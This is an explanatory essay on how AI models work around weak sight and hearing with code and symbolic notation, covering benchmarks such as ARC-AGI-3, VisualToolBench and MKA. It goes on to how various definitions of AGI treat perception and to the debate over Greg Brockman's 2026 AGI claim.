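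When tracing a line, a model can keep its place by colouring in the part it has already followed, then looking at the marked picture before going on. It can also draw pictures from data. The agents in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) had a script for turning grids of numbers into images, including grids they had changed themselves. The researchers didn't compare this with using the numbers alone, so we don't know whether the images helped.

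The most thorough workaround is to convert the whole scene into symbols, such as a list of objects and their positions, and reason from those. Sheet music suits this well because it is already a notation. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 0.84 out of 1 for reading printed string quartets, up from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Code should help with some weaknesses in hearing too. MiMo-Audio misjudged whether a clip lasted longer than 2.4 seconds, but a program could settle that by counting the measurements in the file. At 16,000 a second, 2.4 seconds is 38,400. A program with the original stereo file could also compare the two channels to find a sound's direction, but there is no comparably simple measurement for sarcasm.

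### Tests that allow tools

VisualToolBench, from 2025, tests whether models can use such tools well. It has 1,204 tasks about 2,893 images, in fields including medicine, finance and sport. Models get six tools, one of which runs code to crop, edit or enhance an image and shows them the result. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion the task's writers marked as critical.

When Scale Labs launched *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, the best model, a version of GPT-5, passed 18.44% of the tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now leads the leaderboard with 44.77%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 29.17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 28.97% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 27.52%. The leaderboard has none of the models released in autumn 2026, so the best current model would probably score higher. Scores are also low partly because *VTB* includes only tasks that at least two of three leading models had failed.

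Perception errors accounted for 70–82% of the failures in the original study, so access to tools often didn't stop models from misreading the picture. More tool use didn't guarantee better results, as GPT-5 scored higher with 10,212 tool calls than OpenAI's o3 did with 16,116. Without the tools, GPT-5's performance fell by 11–14%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 2.7%. Scale Labs doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or shares of the score. This matters for GPT-5, because a drop of 11–14 points would have removed most of its score.

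VisualToolBench's leaderboard has no human score, but a similar benchmark does. Flecto's *Agentic-MME* (2026), a summary of a study with 418 image tasks, reports that people scored 93.8%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored 56.3% with tools, and no model scored above 23.0% on the hardest level.

### Games without instructions

The most striking case of a model reducing a scene to symbols comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games. It was made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each game is played on a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

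The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical person who finished a level took *h* actions and the model took *a*, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical report.

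OpenAI's models have since reached the top of the scale:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Brazilian site TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) covers the first perfect score, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for that model on the standard harness.

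The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. On the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted one uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the adapted one. The 99.9% came from a lower setting. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Since better memory was enough to bring the score close to 100%, trouble making out the board can't have been what held the model back on the standard harness.

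On the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who finished the level, so people who gave up don't make the comparison easier for the model.

In its notes on one game, GPT-6 Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing two mechanisms in a set order. In another game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position and direction, and that it was carrying nothing. A line like this replaces as many as 4,096 cells with the few facts the next move depends on. But the notes matter most on the standard harness, and the comparison with people comes from the adapted one, so the notation can't fully explain the model's efficiency.

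ARC Prize also tested the model in a harness that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat, model the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

### Pictures or grids of numbers?

People play ARC-AGI-3 by looking at a coloured board, but the models almost certainly received it as numbers. ARC Prize's *Game Schema* describes each frame as structured text in which every cell is a whole number from 0 to 15. Models reply with the name of an action or a cell's coordinates, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a model doesn't need to be multimodal, and code tools are off by default.

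A harness could still turn the numbers into a picture before passing them to the model. That is unlikely for GPT-6 Astra, because its notes refer to colours by numbers such as 8 and 10, and a model that had only seen a picture would have had no obvious reason to do that.

The scores therefore provide very little evidence about sight. The hard part of turning a scene into symbols is deciding what to record and reading it correctly, and the makers of the ARC-AGI-3 games had already done both. The model still had to work out which cells belonged together and how they moved, which takes spatial reasoning, but it didn't have to interpret an image. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, which uses real photographs and video, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 40 points below people.

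### Does the form of the board matter?

The ARC Prize Foundation meant ARC-AGI-3 to be hard because of reasoning, not perception, and its technical report concludes that neither perception of the frames nor their format limits the leading models. Its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model may have used code to interpret the frames. ARC Prize compares the Duke harness to one in which the model writes and runs Python.

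ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives better support. It examined 160 game replays and found that models often identified what an action did but failed to infer the rule behind it. In a painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these actions into a plan, and it scored zero.

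Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues the opposite, that perception is the main obstacle. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in four forms:

| What the model received | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of numbers | 200–300 | Failed |
| Picture of the board | 12–24 | Solved |
| Picture and a description of the layout | 12 | Solved |
| The same, with code | 6 | Solved |

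Banwait tested a model on an introductory maze level that people finish in about ten actions. The model did far better when given the level as a picture than as rows of digits, which reverses the usual modality gap. On the CrossMath number puzzles, for example, Qwen3.5-Plus did far better from a table than from an image. One possible reason is that a CrossMath table consists of sums to work out, while the walls of a maze are hard to make out in rows of digits. But Banwait tried each form only once, and only on this introductory level.

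In another trial, on a harder level, the model failed with pictures alone but succeeded in six actions when it also had a briefing. Banwait takes this as proof that the model could plan all along. But the briefing explained what the objects did and how the game worked, which players are supposed to discover for themselves, so it helped with much more than perception.

His own agent, Sarbloh, provides a broader test because it uses ordinary code to find the objects on the board and describe how they relate. Adding this description raised the agent's efficiency score on the 25 public games from 59.4% to 63.5%, based on one run with it and one without. That gain is modest for a factor said to determine the results.

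A model can also do very well without pictures. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using only text and files, compared with 30.16% on the standard harness. The result presumably comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers easier to tune a system for. How the board is presented may well matter for some models and levels, but memory and the tools for organising it seem to matter more.

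### Projects at work

Professional work is a better test of how useful the workarounds are, because its files aren't tidy grids. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark in November, with 200 projects from 83 occupations and an average of about seven files per project. An agent might have to read a floor plan, a price list and a set of regulations, then produce a report or a spreadsheet. All the models used the same harness, with tools for running code, viewing images and searching the web.

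Experts wrote an average of 71 criteria for each project and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 5. With $w_j$ as the weight of criterion *j*, and $s_j$ equal to 1 if the agent met it and 0 if not, the project's score is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The main result counts only the harder criteria, which at least one of four earlier models had failed in two or more of its three runs.

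| Model | Harder criteria | All criteria | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6 | 73.3 | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3 | 71.9 | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0 | 71.0 | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2 | 69.3 | $6.03 |

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 56.6% is the average weighted share of the harder criteria that it met, not the share of projects it finished. Singh and colleagues don't report how many projects met every criterion. The top three models' scores are too close to rank them with confidence.

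To see how much sight contributed, the researchers took the image viewer away from Gemini 4 Carbon and left it the code tools. Its score on the harder criteria fell by 5.9 points, and it needed 28% more turns and wrote 40% more tokens. On GDPval, an earlier test of office work, the model scored 88.1% with the viewer and 88.2% without it, so a high score on that test is almost no evidence that a model sees well.

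Two of the projects show where code can replace sight. In one, the agent had to decide from a drawing whether a workshop could make a metal part. Without the viewer, it detected edges, measured them in pixels and worked out the scale from the printed dimensions. It also printed parts of the drawing as Braille dots so that it could read the shapes as text. Its score on the harder criteria fell from 76.3% to 63.3%. One of its two runs nearly matched the results with the viewer, while the other missed holes and walls that were too close together.

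The other project was a road inspection in which photographs showed damage missing from the written log. Without the viewer, the agent tried to map cracks with code and redrew the photographs using text characters, and the score fell from 86.7% to 14.3%. The text version still showed a pothole as a dark cluster, but no run recognised it.

The average loss of 5.9 points measures only how much Carbon's current vision helps. Better vision might help more, so perception could still be a major limit on the benchmark as a whole. If Carbon often misreads drawings even when it can view them, removing the viewer won't lower its score much. Singh and colleagues also note that agents tend to convert files to text even when they could view them, so some of the shortfall may come from not looking. The paper doesn't sort the missed criteria by cause, and only Carbon was tested without the viewer.

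### Operating a computer

A model can work around weak sight more easily on a computer screen than on a road, since most of a screen is text and standard controls. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can carry out long tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. These scores cover the tasks that work offline and include credit for partly finished work, so 72.6% isn't the share of tasks that Astra completed.

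Finding things on the screen doesn't seem to be the main difficulty any more. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well models locate items on detailed professional screens, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools, nearly 16 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.9%. On OSWorld 2.0, the gain was only 7 points.

Even so, a model with 92.7% accuracy that couldn't correct its misses would complete only about 10% of tasks that needed 30 correct clicks. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, which is long enough for many clicks, so it probably notices and corrects most of its misses. The remaining failures could come from losing track of a long task or misunderstanding what the user wants.

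Singh and colleagues, by contrast, write that trouble locating and clicking things is the main cause of failure on tests of this kind. They give no figures for this, and the tests they cite date from 2024 and 2025, before the recent improvement.

### Controlling a humanoid

A model controlling a robot can't rely on labels and menus. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, chance alone could move the score by about ten points in either direction.

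The total doesn't show what caused the 39 failures. The model may have misjudged a distance, chosen the wrong action or moved the body badly. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so researchers could rerun the episodes and give the model those positions as text. A large improvement would point to perception as the cause, while little change would make planning or control more likely.

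### What a translation can keep

A photograph of 1280 by 720 pixels is already a set of about 2.8 million numbers, three for each pixel. A workaround needs a reliable way to produce a much shorter description that still contains what the task depends on.

Print, tables, sheet music and chess positions meet the first condition, because people already have a complete notation for them. But a model that misreads a chessboard will reason from the wrong position. A better reader or a specialised program could remove most of this problem.

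Code can also measure lengths in a flat drawing, the colours of a chart or the duration of a sound. A program can trace an isolated line exactly, but where lines cross it needs a rule for choosing which one to follow. Models that could run code scored higher on BabyVision, which suggests that code makes many visual puzzles easier.

Photographs and everyday scenes usually fail the first condition, because someone has to recognise a pothole, or notice that a woman has dropped her handkerchief, before it can go into a description. Even on the simple boards of ARC-AGI-3, Sarbloh's code mapped the layout of 23 unfamiliar games without error, but its guesses about the objects' purposes, made from a single frame, were right only 6–50% of the time. It could test those guesses by making a move, but a radiologist's assistant looking at one X-ray has no similar way to check.

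As with sight, a model can work around some of its weakness in hearing. A transcript keeps the words, and code can measure pitch or loudness. But whether a pause means hesitation or annoyance depends on the speaker and the situation, and a model has to judge which it is before it can write it down.

Workarounds also take time. Snowflake's *Accuracy at What Cost?* found that the best agents match people's accuracy when searching large collections of documents, but take about five times as much effort. That may be acceptable for a report due tomorrow, but a model usually won't have time to crop, measure and check during a phone call or when a robot is about to drop something.

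## What do definitions of AGI require of sight and hearing?

Some definitions of AGI never mention sight or hearing, while one gives each of them a tenth of the total score. The oldest definitions are broad and don't specify whether a system has to see. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can take over almost any operation that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book that described systems able to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones.

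### Work and skills

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Such a system needs sight or hearing only for work that requires them, and because the definition covers only "most" work, it could fail at some of those tasks and still qualify. If 30% of the value of all work depended on looking and listening in ways that text can't replace, a system that outperformed people only at the rest would qualify, but it would not if the share were 60%.

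The real share is hard to estimate because the need for sight varies so much between jobs. Losing its image viewer lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the average professional project by only a few points, but ruined its road inspection.

A financial test of AGI requires even less sight and hearing. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues write in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

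ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Taken literally, this is the strictest definition of all, since a system would need sight, hearing, touch and movement to learn skills such as reading X-rays, tuning pianos and riding bicycles. ARC Prize's own test, ARC-AGI-3, is much narrower, since its game boards almost certainly reach models as numbers. The organisation expects a future AGI to solve the games on its standard harness, but doesn't accept a perfect score as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

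Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) treats AGI as a matter of degree, grading systems by how well they perform compared with people and by how general they are. How much sight this requires depends on which tasks count towards generality.

### Perception as one of ten faculties

Google DeepMind's newer framework, by Burnell and colleagues, is more specific. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, social cognition and perception. Under perception, it lists abilities for both sight and hearing. The visual abilities range from detecting edges, depth and motion to counting objects and understanding events in a video. The auditory abilities include perceiving pitch and rhythm, telling speakers apart and locating a sound.

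Text counts as a separate sense here because a language model takes in words directly instead of seeing them on a page. Burnell and colleagues call this an easier version of reading. They propose that an AGI should understand text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye.

One proposal is to test each system on private tasks and compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Each system gets ten scores, one for each faculty, instead of a single total. A system that scores below the median person on any faculty has a significant weakness and can't match the generality of human intelligence.

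It is less clear whether weak sight alone would count as such a weakness. Burnell and colleagues say in a footnote that a system may not need every kind of input to behave intelligently, though each is likely to help. The scoring method could also hide weak sight. They leave open how to combine the tasks within a faculty, and the simplest method they mention is to pool the results. A model that was excellent with text and poor with pictures could then score above the median on perception as a whole.

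The framework also affects whether workarounds for weak sight count. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and to give people the same tools. A model could then use code to measure a drawing, but the people it is compared with could use code too.

The framework has not yet yielded results for any real model, because Burnell and colleagues illustrate it only with invented systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in March in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a hackathon to build the tests. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier schemes, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people.

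### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

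| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The points for visual and auditory processing break down as follows:

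| Ability | Task | Points | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Recognising and describing pictures and clips, and spotting anything odd | 4 | 2 |
| Visual | Making pictures and short videos | 3 | 2 |
| Visual | Reasoning about shapes, charts and clocks | 2 | 0 |
| Visual | Scanning, such as solving a maze or counting people | 1 | 0 |
| Auditory | Transcribing clean and noisy speech | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory | Speaking naturally and keeping up a conversation | 3 | 2 |
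| Auditory | Telling speech sounds apart and blending them | 1 | 0 |
| Auditory | Recognising and keeping a rhythm | 1 | 0 |
| Auditory | Judging simple patterns in music | 1 | 0 |

Six of these 20 points are for producing pictures, videos and speech. Without those six, GPT-5 has 2 points out of 7 for sight and 4 out of 7 for hearing, all of them for transcription. It scored nothing for rhythm or music, which fits the finding from other tests that models are weak at hearing anything but words.

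Many of the points are all or nothing. A system earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it is proficient at every kind of task in that group, which includes scoring above 80% on each of five named tests. One of them is SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that on part of SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. The zero for visual reasoning therefore hides a large improvement. If people do about as well on the full test, the 80% threshold is below the average person's score, so a system could earn full marks without seeing as well as people do.

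Another gap concerns what people infer from a scene. GPT-5 earned both points for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a short written story about a shopper and a tin of crisps. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which tests this ability with photographs and video, even the later GPT-6 Astra scored far below people.

The scores also depend partly on who grades them. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, not a fixed set of questions, and usually treat passing a named test as necessary but not sufficient. This makes the scheme harder to game, but they accept that different people may reach different totals. A difference of a few points between two systems may therefore mean little.

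### Why touch and movement are left out

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and physical skill because they want to measure the capabilities of a mind, not the quality of its sensors or actuators. They don't assume that an AGI has a body, so a virtual mouse is enough for the one task that involves moving a pointer. They include physical work in a separate concept, "Replacement AI", which means AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

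This reasoning doesn't fully explain why sight is included but touch is not. A camera is a sensor too, and the visual tasks test how well a system interprets the image, not how good the camera is. A test could treat touch the same way, by giving a system the pressure readings from a robot's hand and asking what the hand is holding. Tests of human intelligence rely mostly on looking, listening and answering, so a list that starts from them will tend to favour the same senses.

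Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, include control of a body or a robot under the faculty of producing outputs. They say touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be useful for cooking or manufacturing, but leave them out of the detailed list because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear.

### How much of GPT-5's total depends on the senses?

At first sight, the senses hardly affected GPT-5's total. It scored 10 of the 20 points for visual and auditory processing, so without those two abilities it would have

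$$\frac{57 - 10}{80} = \frac{47}{80} \approx 59\%.$$

Full marks for sight and hearing would have given it a score of 67% (47 + 20), still 33 points short of AGI.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues also test the senses under other headings. Eight of the ten points for working memory are for tasks that involve pictures, sound or a combination of inputs. One task is to watch a film of up to three hours and answer questions about it. Reasoning includes two points for Raven's matrices, a type of pattern puzzle, shown as pictures, and two for the same kind of puzzle described in words. Five of the speed tasks involve pictures, sound or a screen, at least in some of the examples. The long-term memory tasks include linking faces to names, recalling a film, naming objects in a slideshow and drawing.

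| Ability | Points that involve sight or hearing | GPT-5's score on them |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 10 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 10 | 6 |
| Working memory | 8 | 2 |
| Speed | 5 | 0 |
| Storing long-term memories | 4 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 2 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 12 |

Two of the zeros are inferences, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't fully break down those scores. GPT-5 earned two of the four points for pattern puzzles. Khoja and Hiscott report that models do worse than most people when the puzzles are shown as pictures, but that the top models score 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when the puzzles are described in text. GPT-5 therefore probably earned its two points on text versions. For retrieving memories, GPT-5 earned the same four points for fluency as GPT-4, which could neither take in nor draw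 pictures. The two points GPT-5 missed are probably those for naming objects on sight and for drawing. The table also leaves out a few questions on art history, popular culture and geometry that come with pictures or music.

On this count, GPT-5 scored 12 out of 41 (29%) on the items that involve the senses and 45 out of 59 (76%) on everything else. A perfect text-only system could score about 59% overall.

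GPT-5 missed 43 points, and up to 25 of them could be due to weak or slow senses. That count excludes the four points under long-term storage, because the model also failed the text versions of those tasks. Better sight and hearing could therefore have raised its total to 82% at most. The true figure is probably lower, since several of the 25 points are for drawing, speaking or using a mouse, and some of the speed tasks are in text. Of the other 18 missed points, 10 were for storing memories and four were for avoiding made-up answers.

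So the headings are misleading. GPT-5 lost only 10 points under visual and auditory processing, but weak senses may account for more than half of all the points it missed. Khoja, who is one of the paper's co-authors, and Hiscott likewise name visual processing and continual learning as the biggest remaining challenges. They expect hearing to be easier to fix, because they think the large companies have given it less attention.

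### Are equal weights fair?

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they want the score to reward breadth and don't claim to know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, skill at solving new problems is a good predictor of performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight, but the same may not be true of AI systems. The researchers acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

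But equal weights still favor some abilities over others, depending on how the list divides up the mind. Three of the ten categories here cover memory, so memory counts for 30% and sight for 10%. Google DeepMind's framework groups sight, hearing and text under one of its ten faculties. If the ten faculties were weighted equally, and so were those three parts, sight would count for about 3%. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by not combining the faculties into a total score.

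Adding up scores also lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, a comparison that fits badly with a simple sum.

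### Other ways to average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the ten scores. Let $s_i$ be the score on ability *i* as a fraction of full marks, and let *p* be a number that sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The average is then

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With *p* = 1, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Lower values of *p* penalise weak abilities even more. Fourati's measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

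A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean is zero. Fourati's own measure gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The 24% is based on a total score of 58% for GPT-5. Using the published total of 57% gives 23%.

The table applies all three methods to GPT-5's published scores and to some invented variations. Fourati suggested the one with better memory.

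| Case | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5 with full marks for sight and hearing | 67 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-5 with 30% for storing memories | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Full marks except for GPT-5's sight and hearing | 90 | 87 | 86 |
| Full marks except for zero on sight | 90 | 0 | 38 |

Perfect sight and hearing would have raised GPT-5's score on Fourati's measure far less than a poor but working memory would have. If a system is excellent at everything else, weak senses lower its score by about the same amount under any of the averaging methods. The scores differ sharply only when an ability is missing altogether. Leading models in late 2026 have some sight, though it is weak, so the choice of average matters less for their sight than the dispute might suggest.

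Fourati's figures also depend on the number that replaces a score of zero. Fourati uses about a millionth of full marks, to keep the formula from breaking down, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of zero. If the replacement were 1% of full marks, the geometric mean would be 39% and Fourati's measure would be about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues score in whole points out of 10, so we can't tell from their data whether GPT-5's ability to store memories is zero or just very low.

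It is also unclear whether the rule should apply to the tasks within each ability. When Fourati applies it there, GPT-5's 60% for hearing falls to about 1%, because the model scored zero on speech sounds, rhythm and music. By the same logic, an adult who understands speech perfectly but can't tell one tune from another would score close to zero for hearing. Fourati takes the drop as a sign that the original scores are inflated, but it could equally mean that the rule penalizes weakness in minor skills too heavily.

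Fourati also supports the 24% score for GPT-5 by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the match.

### Scores for newer models

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati's paper includes Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but only on a separate set of 17 benchmarks, so those results can't be compared with GPT-5's 57%.

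Scores on other tests aren't enough to work out a new total. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it might earn the point for adapting to changing rules, which GPT-5 missed, but that is one point out of 100. A new total would also need results on dozens of other tasks, including MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of a space seen from different positions. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, while the definition requires more than 90% on a version of the test.

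In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. To score above 95%, a model must lose fewer than five points in total. GPT-5 lost ten on visual and auditory processing alone, so a model with the same scores in those two areas would reach only 90% even with full marks on everything else.

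## Does weak sight or hearing refute a claim of general intelligence?

Weak sight or hearing counts against a claim of general intelligence only if the claim covers tasks people do by looking or listening. People who announce AGI seldom say which abilities they mean the term to cover. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the most prominent recent announcement on 3 September 2026, the day the company launched GPT-6 Astra.

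### What Brockman claimed

Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He thought people might later date AGI's arrival to about this time, and perhaps to this model. But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, Axios reported on the day.

He was speaking for himself. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. When someone asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contract, as it had been in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Information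 Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said that it was "sort of" here.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. He noted in the same post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

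Brockman gave two clues to what he meant by AGI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that at the launch he linked the start of the "AGI era" to Astra's ability to operate a computer, and said that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of one big moment. In the spring, when he put progress toward AGI at 70 to 80%, he had predicted a "jagged" AGI that could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. "Jagged" means very good at some things and oddly bad at others.

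Sight matters even if AGI is limited to computer work. Astra is good at finding things on a screen, but people also use computers to judge photographs, edit films and check drawings. The road inspection that Gemini 4 Carbon got wrong without its image viewer was computer work too. If tasks like these count as intellectual, weak sight is evidence against Brockman's claim by the standard he set in the spring. Otherwise, he is claiming less than most people would take "general" to mean.

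### Who objected, and why

Most of the experts who disputed the claim in September didn't mention sight or hearing. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. His point was about breadth in general, though picture puzzles would be an obvious place to look for such failures.

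Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that AGI lacked a measurable definition. OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. Astra got its most striking score on ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize said it was not calling the model AGI.

Other critics doubted the scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who accused AI companies of rerunning tests with small changes until they get the best result. It also notes that Astra scored 61 on an independent index of general ability, about the same as its predecessor.

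Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, was more complimentary than usual in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. After Huang's post, he complained that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and said Astra met only one or two of ten criteria (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

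Those criteria come from *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a December 2024 bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage bet that AI would reach that threshold by the end of 2027. The first task is to watch an unfamiliar film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh and explain what the characters want. The fourth is to learn almost any new video game within hours. The other eight cover reading, writing, coding, proof-checking and scientific discovery.

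A system that could neither see nor hear might therefore fail the film and the game and still reach eight, but only by succeeding at everything else, including discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. Marcus also co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which, unlike the list of tasks, makes sight and hearing essential. Under that definition, a system with neither would lose at least 20 points out of 100.

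### The case for requiring human-level senses

The simplest argument that it does is that "general" means broad. A system that reads very well but can't tell which way a person is facing has a large gap in an ordinary human ability. On the non-specialist questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1%.

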